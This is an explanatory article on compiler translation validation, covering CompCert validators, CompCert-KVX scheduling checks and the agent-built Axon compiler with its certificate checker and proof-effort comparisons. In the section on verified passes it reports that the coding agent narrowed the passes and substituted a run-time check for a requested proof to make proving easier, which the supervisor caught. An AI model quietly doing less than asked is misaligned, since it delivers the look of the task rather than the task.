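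The fully expanded expression for `r1` contains the starting value of `r0` twice, the one for `r2` four times and the one for `r3` eight times. After 40 such instructions the count is about a trillion. Memory doesn't fill up, because both operands of each addition can point to the same stored expression. But the comparison function followed every pointer as if it led to a new expression, so its running time could double with each instruction.

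Hash-consing avoids the repeated work. The validator keeps a table of every expression it has built. Before creating a new one, it checks the table for an expression with the same operator and operands, and reuses it if it exists. Identical expressions therefore always have the same memory address, so the validator can compare two expressions of any size by comparing their addresses. Building the symbolic state of a block of n instructions takes time proportional to n log n. Tristan and Leroy knew of this solution but had no Coq library for it.

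According to *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling*, the 2008 checker never entered the official CompCert because its running time was exponential. Six, Boulmé and Monniaux solved this problem in 2020 with a symbolic-execution checker that uses hash-consing. Their theorem has to assume that two expressions with the same address are equal.

### Very long instruction words and superblocks

The 2020 checker belongs to CompCert-KVX, a version of CompCert that researchers at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble developed with the chip maker Kalray. Kalray's processors use very long instruction words (VLIW), so the compiler must group instructions into bundles that start at the same time. The processors do not reorder instructions, so they depend heavily on the compiler for speed. The scheduler works on assembly code, after register allocation, and the checker compares basic blocks. It needs no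 information about how long each instruction takes. *Code Transformations to Increase Prepass Scheduling Opportunities in CompCert* (Fasse, 2021) explains that this relies on the processor stalling whenever a result is late, so a poor schedule only slows the program down.

The group later used the checker on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture, to validate scheduling and the replacement of pairs of load instructions with single instructions that load two values (Gourdin 2021). Both optimisations change how a block computes its results but not the results themselves, so the same comparison covers both.

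Basic blocks give a scheduler little room, as programs typically execute only three to six instructions between branches. CompCert-KVX therefore also schedules superblocks, which have one entry but may have several exits. Suppose a scheduler moves a multiplication above an exit:

```
before                 after
if c goto out          x := a * b
x := a * b             if c goto out
```

When the program leaves through `out`, `x` now holds a different value. This is harmless if no instruction after `out` reads `x` before setting it. The 2008 validator for traces would still reject the change, because it compares every register at the end of every path. The superblock checker compares only the live registers at each exit, so it needs a list of them. The compiler attaches this information to the code in a form that a proof covers. The moved instruction must also be unable to crash, since it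 now runs on a path where the original program skipped it.

This scheduler runs before register allocation and works on RTL, so the same checker serves every processor CompCert supports. It assumes that the oracle has divided each function into superblocks and that every exit leads to the start of a superblock.

Fasse's project shows which changes to an oracle require changes to the checker. He added a pass that renames registers within superblocks, which gives the scheduler more freedom, and the checker accepted its output without modification. To move instructions below an exit and leave copies on the exit path, he had to change the semantics of the intermediate language and the symbolic execution, and he finished the new proofs except for one lemma. The schedules improved dramatically on a few benchmarks and generally got no worse on others.

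### Moving work out of loops

The validators described so far compare loop-free stretches of code. Tristan and Leroy expected the hardest cases to be optimisations that move calculations across loop boundaries. In 2009 they addressed one of these, lazy code motion, which inserts a calculation early so that later points in the program, including points inside a loop, can reuse the result.

A validator has to check two facts about such a change. Wherever the new program reuses a stored result, the result must still be up to date. And wherever the new program calculates something early, the calculation must not introduce a crash. For example, the loop below never divides if `n` is zero:

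```
while (i < n) { s := s + x / d;  i := i + 1 }
```

If a compiler moves `x / d` in front of the loop, the program crashes when `n` and `d` are both zero. So the validator must show that the original program would always have performed the division.

CompCert never adopted this validator either. Monniaux and Six attribute this partly to its cost on large functions, and cite Tristan's thesis, according to which one of its analyses takes cubic time. Their own design gets a similar effect from two simpler passes. An untrusted program first copies the first iteration of each small innermost loop and places it in front of the loop:

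```
while (c) { body }    becomes    if (c) { body; while (c) { body } }
```

The oracle also returns a map f from each point in the new code to the point in the old code that it copies. The checker confirms that each instruction is identical to its original. If an instruction at p′ continues to s′, then the original instruction at f(p′) must continue to f(s′). The checker accepts any duplication of code, including other loop transformations that only copy instructions and redirect jumps.

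The other pass is common subexpression elimination, which replaces a calculation with a copy when a register already holds the result. If the loop body contains `t := a * b` and changes neither `a` nor `b`, the copied iteration has already put the product in `t`. The calculation inside the loop then becomes `t := t`, which later passes delete. The copied iteration runs only if the loop would have run, so the new program never does a division or load that the original would have skipped.

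To make the replacement, the compiler has to know that `t = a * b` holds each time round the loop. An untrusted analysis proposes a set of such equations for every point in the function. These are certificates rather than hints, because a false equation would lead to wrong code. The checker requires the set at the function's entry to be empty. For each instruction I that leads from point p to point q, it also requires

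S_q ⊆ I♯(S_p),

where S_p and S_q are the proposed sets and I♯(S_p) contains the equations that are guaranteed after I if S_p holds before it. In the example, `t = a * b` holds when the program first reaches the loop, and no instruction in the loop makes it false, so the check succeeds. Proved code then performs the replacement.

A write to memory normally invalidates every equation about a value in memory. The checker keeps an equation if the write and the equation's memory access are to different global variables or to separate positions relative to the same address. The checker constantly compares sets of equations, so Monniaux and Six number the equations and store the sets with hash-consing as well.

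The elimination pass takes 2,700 lines and the library for sets another 1,500. An alternative extension of CompCert, which converts the program to a form that makes such optimisations easier and verifies them there, has about 53,000 lines, though it is also more general. Monniaux and Six measured the speed of the compiled programs on four processors:

| Processor | Average change in cycles from the two passes | Average cycles compared with GCC's second optimisation level |
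|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A53 | −16% | +10% |
| RISC-V Rocket | −10% | +29% |
| Intel Xeon | −21% | +21% |
| Kalray KV3 | −11% | +8% |

The gains varied widely between programs. One matrix calculation on the Xeon took less than half as many cycles as before, while several programs hardly changed. On the Cortex-A53, most of the gain came from combining the two passes, because CompCert already had a weaker form of common subexpression elimination. The compiled files grew by about 5% on AArch64. For larger functions, common subexpression elimination took less compilation time than register allocation.

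The Verimag group now develops its work in Chamois, a successor to CompCert-KVX. By 2023 the group had combined the superblock checker with invariants from the oracle, and could validate lazy code motion and strength reduction, which replaces a multiplication in a loop with repeated addition.

### Software pipelining

Software pipelining overlaps the iterations of a loop so that the processor can, for example, load the next number while it adds the current one. This changes the loop body, so no iteration of the new loop matches one of the old. Tristan and Leroy nevertheless found, in *A simple, verified validator for software pipelining* (2010), that symbolic evaluation was enough to check the transformation.

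Take a loop whose body B first loads a number (L) and then adds it to a sum (A), so B = L; A. The pipelined version has three parts:

```
P = L        start the first iteration
S = A; L     finish one iteration and start the next
E = A        finish the last iteration
```

The program runs P once, S repeatedly and E once. Write ≡ for "gives the same symbolic state". Checking the result comes down to two comparisons of code without loops:

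P; E ≡ B and S; E ≡ E; B.

In the example, both sides of each comparison are the same sequence of instructions. Suppose the program runs S three times. Applying the right-hand rule repeatedly moves E left past each S and turns that S into a B, so P; S; S; S; E ≡ P; E; B; B; B. By the left-hand rule, this equals B; B; B; B, or four iterations of the original loop. The same argument works for any number of repetitions. If the pipeline overlaps more iterations, the rules use powers of B instead of single copies.

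The argument assumes that the new code has these three parts and that S runs the right number of times. Tristan and Leroy proved their validator sound and report that it appears to accept the output of most schedulers of this kind. Monniaux and Six still listed software pipelining among CompCert's missing optimisations in 2021.

### Loop restructuring

Some optimisations change the order of whole iterations. Loop interchange, for instance, swaps an outer and an inner loop:

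```
for i: for j: A[i][j] := A[i][j] + 1
for j: for i: A[i][j] := A[i][j] + 1
```

The upper version goes through the array row by row and the lower one column by column, which can greatly affect speed because of how processors fetch memory. Both produce the same final array, but after one round of the outer loop, the upper version has updated a row and the lower one a column. For a 1,000-by-1,000 array, their memories do not agree again until all million updates are complete. A validator that compares states at the top of each loop finds a mismatch almost immediately.

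The difference between the two versions grows with the array, so no fixed fragment such as E accounts for it, unlike in software pipelining. A validator would have to show, for every possible array size, that any two updates whose order changes affect different elements. That requires reasoning about inequalities between array indices, which a validator cannot do if it treats memory as a single object. Loop fusion, which merges two loops into one, and tiling, which processes an array in small rectangles, raise the same problem.

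One way round this is to prove a transformation correct as a general rule, then check only that the rule applies. University of Washington course notes from 2026 describe PEC, a 2009 system by Kundu, Tatlock and Lerner that does this for transformations including interchange and fusion. According to the notes, the proofs become harder as the optimisations become more complex. The polyhedral model represents the iterations of nested loops as points in a geometric shape. *Verified Code Generation for the Polyhedral Model* (Courant and Leroy, 2021) addresses another part of the problem, which is turning that representation back into loops.

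Other optimisations fail validation because of the definition of refinement. Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so adding a list of numbers in a different order can change the total. Reordering is often useful because it lets the compiled program add several numbers at once, but CompCert's semantics gives the sum one value, and refinement does not permit a different one. Monniaux and Six mention a smaller example, in which a processor calculates `a * b + c` in one step and rounds once instead of twice. The C standard sometimes allows this, but a sound validator for CompCert must reject it whenever it changes the result.

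## How did a coding agent build a compiler around a certificate checker?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the Axon compiler in 34 days with the models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It wrote all the code and proofs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. CompCert's developers wrote a separate validator for each family of changes, but Axon has a single checker for all its optimisations because each one supplies a certificate with the facts that make its changes correct. Rinard, who had proposed such certificates in 1999, was the only supervisor and published the compiler in May 2026. He read none of the optimisation code, since the checker should reject any wrong result that code produces.

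### Proved translations, checked optimisations

Axon compiles a small language modelled on Fortran. A program has a fixed set of variables, which hold 64-bit integers, floating-point numbers, booleans or one-dimensional arrays of these. It can use `if` and `while`, but it cannot define procedures or allocate memory as it runs. These limits make checking much easier than in C, where a write through a pointer might change almost any variable. In Axon's language, a write to one array never affects another. Rinard thinks the missing features matter less if agents write the programs, because an agent can easily rewrite a two-dimensional array as a one-dimensional one.

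The compiler handles each program in three forms:

```
syntax tree
    |   translation, proved for all programs
three-address code
    |   nine optimisations, each checked when it runs
three-address code
    |   translation, proved for all programs
assembly code (64-bit ARM)
```

In three-address code, each instruction performs a single operation. The statement `s := s + a * b` becomes `t := a * b` followed by `s := s + t`, and jumps replace the `while` loops.

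Since a rejected translation would leave Axon with nothing to compile, the agent proved that both translations always succeed. Its totality theorem is that Axon produces assembly code for every well-formed program. The agent also proved that the assembly code can only halt, stop at a division by zero or an out-of-bounds array access, or run forever, and that the source program can do the same.

An optimisation can fail with no worse result than a slower program. Optimisations also tend to use complicated algorithms that developers keep adjusting, and each change to a proved pass can require repairing its proof. Rinard (2026) later found in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* that proving an optimisation took the agent roughly ten times as much effort as writing one for the checker.

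The proofs of the translations exposed mistakes that tests might well have missed. In one case, Axon generated no code for copying a floating-point variable if the original was on the stack and the copy was in a register. The agent could not finish the proof until it added the missing case.

The nine optimisations include constant propagation, common subexpression elimination and the removal of unreachable code and unused assignments. Another combines a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. CompCert's semantics forbids this when it changes the rounding. Axon's checker accepts it because Axon's semantics defines the combined instruction as rounding twice, although the real instruction rounds once.

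Register allocation is also among the nine. Three-address code reserves some variable names for the processor's registers, so the allocator can replace variables with registers without changing the form of the program. The allocator's certificate contains equations such as "register 3 in the new program equals `x` in the old one". CompCert's validator works out such equations itself, whereas Axon's checker gets them from the allocator and only has to confirm them. Overlapping storage caused trouble here too, because integers and booleans have different register names in three-address code but share the same machine registers. The proof of the translation to assembly requires that a write to one register leave the others unchanged, and it failed until the agent added a check that different names refer to different machine registers.

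### What a certificate contains

The certificate format has to suit all nine optimisations. According to Rinard, a certificate lists the program's observable variables and the type of every variable. The rest consists of claims about the original and transformed programs.

Single-program invariants are facts about one of the two programs. Each gives the value of a variable at a particular instruction, such as `d = 4`.

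Relational invariants connect the two programs. For every instruction in the transformed program, the certificate names a corresponding instruction in the original. It also lists pairs of expressions, one from each program, that have equal values when the programs reach those instructions.

For each step the transformed program can take from one instruction to another, the certificate's transitions list the path that the original program takes. This path can contain one step, several or none. For example, if an optimisation deletes an unused assignment, one step of the transformed program can correspond to two steps of the original.

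The checker uses these claims to complete a proof by induction. It assumes that the two programs are at corresponding instructions and that the listed pairs are equal. When the transformed program takes a step, the original follows the path in the certificate, and the checker confirms that the pairs listed at the new instructions are also equal. If this works for every possible step, the original program can match a run of the transformed program of any length.

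The guarantee depends on which program's runs the other program must match. Rinard's 1999 report required that for each run of the original program that finishes, the transformed program have a run that finishes with the same results. Taken alone, this would let a compiler replace an endless loop with a program that halts and returns anything, because an endless loop has no finished run to match. *Credible Compilation with Pointers*, by Rinard and Marinov, instead required the original program to match each finished run of the transformed program, which is the direction refinement requires. It still considered only runs that finish, so it did not rule out turning a program that halts into one that never does. Axon rules this out by also requiring that if the transformed program can run forever, the original can too.

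### A certificate worked by hand

The following program divides `s` by 4 until it is no greater than `n`, and counts the divisions in `k`. All the variables are integers. Constant propagation has replaced `d` with 4 in line 2:

```
     original              transformed
1:   d := 4                d := 4
2:   s := s / d            s := s / 4
3:   k := k + 1            k := k + 1
4:   if s > n goto 2       if s > n goto 2
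5:   halt                  halt
```

Each line of the transformed program corresponds to the line with the same number in the original, which keeps the certificate short:

| Line | Invariant of the original | Equal in both programs | Path for each next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | d, s, k, n | 1 → 2 |
| 2 | d = 4 | d, s, k, n | 2 → 3 |
| 3 | d = 4 | d, s, k, n | 3 → 4 |
| 4 | d = 4 | d, s, k, n | 4 → 2 or 4 → 5 |
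| 5 | d = 4 | d, s, k, n | none |

The checker first goes through the instructions one at a time to check that `d = 4` holds wherever the table lists it, as in Rinard's example with `x` and `y`. It does, because line 1 sets `d` to 4 and no other line changes it.

Next, the checker compares the two programs step by step. At line 2, the original computes `s / d` and the transformed program computes `s / 4`. These are equal because the invariant says `d` is 4. Since `s` was equal in both programs before the division, it is equal afterwards. The other instructions are identical and start from equal values. At line 4, both programs compare the same `s` with the same `n`, so they branch in the same direction. When they halt, the observable variables have the same values.

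Axon's checker divides this work among 31 conditions. These are the ones that matter most for constant propagation:

| Condition | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `invariants_preserved` | Executing an instruction turns the invariants before it into those claimed after it | Only line 1 changes d |
| `all_transitions` | For each possible next step, the original can follow the listed path, makes the same array writes and arrives with the listed pairs equal | s / d equals s / 4 |
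| `div_preservation` | The change introduces no division by zero | 4 is not zero, and d = 4 |
| `bounds_preservation` | The change introduces no array access out of bounds | There are no arrays |
| `bool_vars_covered` | The relational invariants cover every variable in a branch condition | Line 4 lists s and n |

The condition on division requires every division in the transformed program to correspond to one in the original. The checker accepts the new division if both use the same variable, with the same value, as the divisor. It also accepts a new divisor that is a nonzero number, as in the example, if an invariant shows that the old divisor was not zero. Without that invariant, the transformed program could continue where the original would have stopped with an error.

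The checker requires each array access to correspond to an access of the same kind, either a load or a store. Both must use the same array, with the same size and index.

### Breaking the certificate

Suppose line 3 were `d := d + 1` in both programs, and an optimiser still replaced `d` with 4 in line 2. The transformed program would give the wrong result. With `s` = 100 and `n` = 10, the original computes 100 / 4 = 25 and then 25 / 5 = 5, but the transformed program computes 25 and then 25 / 4, which rounds down to 6.

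If the optimiser submits the same invariants as before, `invariants_preserved` fails. The invariant before line 3 is `d = 4`, so `d` must be 5 after line 3, but the invariant at line 4 is still `d = 4`. If the optimiser removes the false invariants about `d` from the loop, `all_transitions` fails at line 2 because the checker can no longer show that `s / d` equals `s / 4`. `div_preservation` also fails, because no invariant shows that `d` is nonzero. The soundness theorem guarantees that no other certificate would pass, since the transformed program does not refine the original.

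The checker can also reject a correct optimisation because its certificate is wrong. In the original example, if the certificate left out `n` from the pairs at line 4, `bool_vars_covered` would fail even though the programs agree. Axon's optimisation for removing unused assignments made the opposite mistake at first. After deleting an assignment, it generated a certificate in which the variable in the transformed program still had the deleted assignment's value. The checker rejected these certificates, and the agent corrected the code that generated them.

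Rinard describes a similar failure in constant propagation. If `d` is always 4, a test such as `d > 0` always succeeds. The agent's optimiser detected this but left the conditional jump in the program, with no certificate entry for the branch the program would never take. The checker examines every successor of a jump, so it rejected the certificate. The agent fixed this by replacing such jumps with unconditional ones, which have only one successor.

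In other cases the checker was at fault. It rejected correct certificates for programs where an instruction jumped to itself, or where both branches of a condition led to the next instruction. An optimiser could have avoided these cases, but the agent extended the checker instead, which meant updating its soundness proof.

### Moving constants out of loops

The optimisation that caused the most trouble moves assignments of constants out of loops. Here is an example, with matching numbers for matching instructions:

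```
     original              transformed
1:   i := 0                i := 0
2:   c := 8                c := 8
3:   s := s + c            s := s + c
4:   i := i + 1            i := i + 1
5:   if i < n goto 2       if i < n goto 3
```

The programs differ only in where the loop begins. The original sets `c` to 8 in every iteration, while the transformed program sets it only once. When the transformed program jumps from line 5 to line 3, the original must follow the path 5 → 2 → 3, which sets `c` again. For `c` to be equal in both programs at line 3, it must already be 8 in the transformed program. The certificate therefore needs the invariant `c = 8` for the transformed program, as well as relational invariants and a two-step transition.

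The agent wrote the certificate-generating code for every other optimisation without supervision, but for this one it needed several hints from Rinard about the structure of the certificate. When the certificates still failed, Rinard suggested adding code to print the relevant part of the certificate at the point of failure. The agent then found and fixed the remaining mistakes largely by itself.

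At that stage the certificates were correct, but the checker rejected them. It supported comparisons only if a variable was on the left, and this optimisation led to comparisons such as `8 < n`. The agent first made small repairs and eventually rewrote the checker to handle general expressions. This took from day 22 to day 24 of the project and required changes throughout the soundness proof. A certificate can supply useful facts so that the checker doesn't have to search for them, but the checker still needs enough algebra to verify that those facts are sufficient.

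An early version of the optimisation was also unsound. It assumed that if a loop assigns a constant to a variable, the variable has that value throughout the loop. This is false for a loop that sets `c` to 8 and later to 9, and the checker rejected the certificate when such a loop came up. But the assumption holds, and the optimisation is useful, for loops that give each variable at most one value. A compiler with a checker can safely keep an unsound pass like this. Rinard and Marinov had predicted that compiler developers would deliberately accept less reliable passes to speed up development.

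### Thirty-four days

Rinard described the certificate format in a prompt on the first day and referred the agent to his 1999 report. The agent wrote the checker as a logical formula, which is convenient for proofs but cannot run. It added an executable version on Rinard's instructions. It had proved the two versions equivalent by day 3 and the checker sound by day 6. It added the translation from syntax trees on day 4 and the translation to assembly on day 7. The agent modelled only the ARM instructions that the compiler uses.

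The agent added the Livermore kernels, a set of numerical benchmark programs, on day 18. They exposed bugs immediately, and the kernels did not all run correctly until day 20. Later changes occasionally broke one again, most recently on day 28. By then the agent had essentially finished the main proofs, but it was still connecting them to the code that runs the passes, which took until day 33.

The finished compiler has 38,188 lines of Lean, not counting comments and blank lines. About 31,000 of these are theorems and their proofs. The rest includes these components:

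| Component | Lines of code | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate checker | About 1,000 | Proof of over 4,500 lines |
| All nine optimisations | About 1,350 | Checked on each run |
| Semantics of the source language | About 200 | None: defines correct behaviour |
| Semantics of the assembly language | About 500 | None: models the processor |
| Parser | About 650 | Unverified |
| Assembly printer | About 580 | Unverified |

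About half of the optimisation code generates certificates. The checker is therefore larger than all the code that optimises programs, and its proof is several times larger than the checker. This would not be worthwhile for a single optimisation, and the checker would not meet Leroy's condition that the validator be smaller and simpler than the pass. But one soundness theorem covers all nine optimisations and any others that can be justified in the same certificate format.

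The certificate checker also covers later changes to the compiler's passes. Rinard asked the agent to study the generated assembly code and suggest improvements, and the agent proposed a different rule for deciding which variables to spill. The new rule made programs up to 1.85 times as fast. The agent wrote it within a few minutes, and the whole task took less than an hour, most of it spent compiling and running benchmarks. No proof had to change, and Rinard did not look at the code before or after the change.

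The first version of CompCert was also about 38,000 lines long and took about two person-years. The comparison favors Axon, because C is a far larger language and CompCert had few precedents to follow. Rinard thinks earlier verified compilers were almost certainly in the agent's training data. The agent's only supervisor had invented the technique, and he intervened at several points where a less expert supervisor might not have known what to suggest. Anthropic has since released newer models, so coding agents may now be able to do more alone than they did on Axon. Rinard used Opus 4.8 for the later random tests.

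### How fast the compiled programs run

There are 24 Livermore kernels, each a short numerical calculation in Fortran. The agent translated each one into Axon's language, and Rinard compared the results with GNU Fortran on an Apple laptop. He chose the number of repetitions so that Axon's optimised code would take about 20 seconds. These are some of the running times, in seconds:

| Kernel | Axon, unoptimised | Axon, optimised | GNU Fortran, unoptimised | GNU Fortran, level 2 |
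|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 58.6 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 18.7 |
| Equation of state | 235.2 | 20.6 | 53.3 | 5.2 |
| Two-dimensional hydrodynamics | 210.5 | 19.6 | 53.4 | 2.9 |
| Matrix multiplication | 186.7 | 20.2 | 54.6 | 4.0 |
| Planck distribution | 36.9 | 20.0 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Finding a minimum | 53.5 | 20.2 | 25.2 | 103.8 |

Axon's optimisations make the kernels more than five times as fast on average (geometric mean), and more than ten times as fast in four cases. The optimised code runs faster than unoptimised GNU Fortran code on all but three kernels. It takes 2.18 times as long on average as code compiled at GNU Fortran's second optimisation level. Rinard says that Axon's code is faster than GNU Fortran's at that level on three kernels, but the published times show only two.

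The last kernel in the table distorts the average. GNU Fortran's optimiser made that kernel about four times slower by replacing a branch with instructions that have to wait for one another. Without this kernel, Axon's code takes about 2.4 times as long as the optimised Fortran on average.

The agent attributed the remaining gap to register allocation, array bounds checks and vectorisation, in which one instruction processes several numbers. The Fortran programs contain no bounds checks. Axon needs them because its semantics requires a program to stop at an invalid access. It removes a check when it can prove that the index is in range.

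Part of the problem comes from an early decision to make each array access a single instruction in the three-address code. The processor has to calculate where the array starts before it can read an element. Doing this calculation once, before the loop, would be faster, but an optimiser cannot move half an instruction. No certificate can help, because the three-address code cannot express the improved program. Rinard suggests separating the two steps in the intermediate form, which would also require changes to the semantics, the checker and the proofs.

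Axon compiles much more slowly than GNU Fortran, which takes 0.10 to 0.14 seconds per kernel. With optimisations, Axon takes 0.37 to 103 seconds, even after the agent made the slowest compilations five times faster by replacing lists with hash maps and stopping one calculation once its result no longer changed. Without optimisations, the slowest kernel takes about one second. Checking the certificates takes up roughly 90% or more of the optimisation time for the simpler optimisations, but less than 2% for register allocation, the most complex of the nine.

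## Is checking cheaper than having the AI prove the pass correct?

Checking cut the amount of proof roughly tenfold in CompCert's register allocator, but hardly at all for list scheduling. These comparisons are loose because different people wrote the proofs, years apart. Rinard made a direct comparison in May 2026, supervising Claude Code with Opus 4.7 as it built the same three optimisations twice for Axon, once with certificates and once with a proof for all inputs. The certificate versions took roughly a tenth of the agent's time, or about a quarter if we include repairs to the certificate checker along the way. Neither figure includes the time spent building the checker.

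### The same passes, built twice

Rinard started from a version of Axon that had the certificate checker and its soundness proof but no real optimisations. The agent first added a pass that removes unreachable code. It then extended this pass to remove dead assignments, which store values that no instruction reads, and finally added constant propagation. The agent wrote each certificate version before the verified one, so any effect of the order probably favoured the verified versions.

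| Work | Active time (h:min) | Tokens (millions) | Proof lines added | Supervisor's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code, certificates | 0:18 | 0.49 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable code, verified | 5:58 | 12.27 | 4,348 | 21 |
| Dead assignments, certificates | 1:05 | 1.86 | 0 | 7 |
| Dead assignments, verified | 8:11 | 16.35 | 8,158 | 37 |
| Constant propagation, certificates | 1:10 | 1.75 | 0 | 15 |
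| Constant propagation, verified | 9:40 | 17.86 | 6,131 | 59 |
| All updates to the certificate checker | 3:55 | 7.04 | 791 | 24 |

Active time is the time the agent spent thinking or exchanging messages with Rinard. The verified versions took 19.9 times as much active time for unreachable code, 7.6 times as much for dead assignments and 8.3 times as much for constant propagation. The ratios for tokens, the units of text the model generates, are slightly higher. Nearly all the extra work went into proofs. The last column shows how often Rinard intervened rather than how much he explained, because his prompts were short, with a median of 42 characters.

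The certificate versions needed no proofs of their own, but the checker rejected some of their correct certificates, so the agent had to extend the checker and repair its soundness proof. The most expensive update added a shortcut for common cases, which made the checker more than three times as fast.

Together, the updates took longer than the 2 hours 33 minutes the agent spent on the certificate versions themselves. With the updates included, the certificate route took 6 hours 28 minutes, while the verified route took 23 hours 49 minutes, or 3.7 times as long. The verified route also used 4.2 times as many tokens. Rinard gives a range of 3.5 to 4.3, which seems to cover both time and tokens.

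He regards the updates as infrastructure, since a repair made for one optimisation also helps all later ones. On this view, the higher ratios better indicate how much work the next pass will take. That is somewhat optimistic, because any new pass may need reasoning that the checker lacks, as moving constants out of loops did during Axon's original development.

The checker also needed a long proof, originally over 4,500 lines and now about 5,300 with the updates. The proofs for the three verified passes total 18,637 lines. By the second pass, the checker had therefore saved at least as many lines of proof as it required.

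All these figures come from one agent and one supervisor, who invented the certificate approach. The optimisations are among the simplest that compilers perform, and Rinard expects a larger gap for complicated ones.

### How the verified passes shrank

The agent repeatedly made the verified passes do less so that they would be easier to prove correct. Its first verified pass for unreachable code replaced unreachable instructions with `halt` instead of deleting them, because deleting an instruction renumbers the ones after it and the proof then has to account for every changed jump.

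The agent also had to prove that the pass correctly identifies which instructions are reachable. Instead, without being asked to, it made the pass check its answer on every run and skip the optimisation if the check failed. Such a check can be very simple. Let R be the set of instructions that the search reports as reachable, and suppose that

- R contains the program's first instruction, and
- every instruction that can follow a member of R is also in R.

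Rinard asked for a verified pass, and the agent wrote a small validator with an untrusted oracle inside it. The oracle searches for a part of the program, R, and the validator checks it. If the check passes, execution can never leave R, so it's safe to delete everything else, however the search found R. The validator was sound, but it did not guarantee that the pass would always optimise. Rinard had the agent replace the check with a proof.

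The verified pass for dead assignments started out even narrower. It handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment, and it considered an assignment dead only if no instruction anywhere in the program read the variable. Take these three lines:

```
x := a * b
x := 0
s := s + x
```

The first assignment is dead because the second overwrites `x` before anything reads it. The early version would have kept that assignment because the third line reads `x`. Rinard noticed the restrictions and had the agent remove them, which took several sessions. A correctness proof cannot reveal such restrictions, because a pass that does nothing also satisfies the definition of refinement.

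The certificate version had its own gap at first, missing assignments whose values were used only by other dead assignments. The agent fixed this by repeating the analysis until it found nothing more to remove. The agent left the same gap in the verified version, again to make the proof easier. Rinard later closed it by having the compiler run a separate version of the pass repeatedly.

The agent also chose slower algorithms for the verified passes. To find reachable instructions, the certificate version visits each instruction once, while the verified version originally swept through the whole program repeatedly. The other verified passes made similar sweeps, and verified constant propagation was too slow to use on the larger Livermore kernels. At Rinard's direction, the agent replaced the sweeps with worklist algorithms, which revisit an instruction only when new information might affect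 it. This made the analysis of dead assignments 137 times faster on average (geometric mean).

Even the finished verified pass contains a run-time check. The new algorithm for dead assignments ends with one full sweep to confirm that its result is stable. The sweep is redundant, because the algorithm stops only when the result is stable, but the proof depends on it.

### Compile times

A verified pass has no certificates to generate or check, so one might expect it to run faster. On small programs it does. Here are the times in milliseconds for a small kernel that computes differences between neighbouring numbers and for the large hydrodynamics kernel:

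| Step | Constants, small | Constants, large | Dead code, small | Dead code, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified pass | 0.64 | 4,127 | 0.21 | 607 |
| Optimise | 0.02 | 25 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Generate certificate | 0.02 | 4 | 0.40 | 136 |
| Check certificate | 1.78 | 401 | 1.74 | 396 |
| Certificate route, total | 1.82 | 430 | 2.22 | 536 |

"Dead code" is the combined pass that removes unreachable code and dead assignments. Checking took most of the time on the certificate route in all four cases. On the large kernel, however, verified constant propagation took almost ten times as long as optimising, generating the certificate and checking it combined. The verified pass added over four seconds to a compilation that otherwise took about one second.

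In his paper on Axon's development, Rinard writes that the certificate versions are often faster even with checking. His measurements support this for constant propagation, where the certificate version was faster on 11 of the 24 kernels, generally the larger ones. For the dead-code pass, the certificate version was faster only on the hydrodynamics kernel.

The verified passes are slow partly because they still use lists where the certificate versions use hash maps, which find entries much faster. Rinard thinks that with enough work the verified passes could run nearly as fast as the unchecked optimisers. If so, they would take less compile time than the certificate versions, but the proofs would require more work.

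Checking takes almost the same time for both optimisations, presumably because the checker goes through the whole program whatever the pass has changed. Several simple optimisations can therefore share one certificate and one check, which is one reason to remove unreachable code and dead assignments together.

### Full proofs are getting cheaper

Agents have also produced long proofs in other projects. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a proof for a pass in CertiRocq, a compiler for the language of the Rocq proof assistant. The pass names every intermediate result, so that `f (g x)` becomes `let y = g x in let z = f y in z`. Paraskevopoulou had tried to verify it by hand and given up. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced a 7,783-line proof in about 96 hours. The human proof for a closely related pass had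 5,294 lines and took several months.

The agent relied heavily on the human proof. Paraskevopoulou first asked it to finish her abandoned attempt, but it kept repeating the same unsuccessful steps. She then told it to start again and follow the structure of the related proof. Even then, its first version of the main theorem was unusable because it described each expression in isolation. Proving that `let x = e1 in e2` compiles correctly requires applying the theorem to `e1` with the compiled form of `e2` as the code that runs next, so the theorem must hold for any code that might follow. The agent corrected the theorem after she pointed out the problem.

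Paraskevopoulou fixed two proof commands herself but wrote no other proof code. The 96 hours are elapsed time, including long stretches when the agent worked unattended. She did not record her own hours, so the 96 hours can't be compared with Rinard's active times.

The finished theorem covered only programs that terminate. The usual method for programs that run forever requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the source. The agent found a counterexample, a function call that takes three steps in the source language and two after compilation, but couldn't find a way around it. Paraskevopoulou reports in a blog post that April, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), that agents have since extended the proof to nonterminating programs and to a richer source language. She found GPT-5.4 considerably more effective than the model she had used before,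 though the work still involved "frustration and limitations".

Lean (2026) describes a larger proof, in which Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which is roughly four or five times as long. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

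Simple passes in a simple setting need much less work. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, reports that ten agents built a small language called Radix, with five verified optimisations, in one weekend. The whole project has about 7,400 lines, fewer than the proof for dead assignments alone in Rinard's experiment. However, Radix interprets programs and does not produce machine code.

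The largest of these compiler projects is Solidus, which the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm describes in *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*. Paradigm's agents wrote and verified a compiler from Yul, an intermediate language for smart contracts, to the bytecode that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. This took over 1,700 hours of agent time and would have cost about $150,000 at standard prices. According to Paradigm, no human read or wrote any of the code.

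But people had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable, and they rescued a proof that the agents had wasted days on. A contract can call other contracts, and the agents were trying to prove that the source and compiled programs agree for every possible state of those other contracts. Paradigm's staff suggested treating everything outside the contract as a black box that gives the same answer to the same call. This claim is stronger but turned out to be easier to prove.

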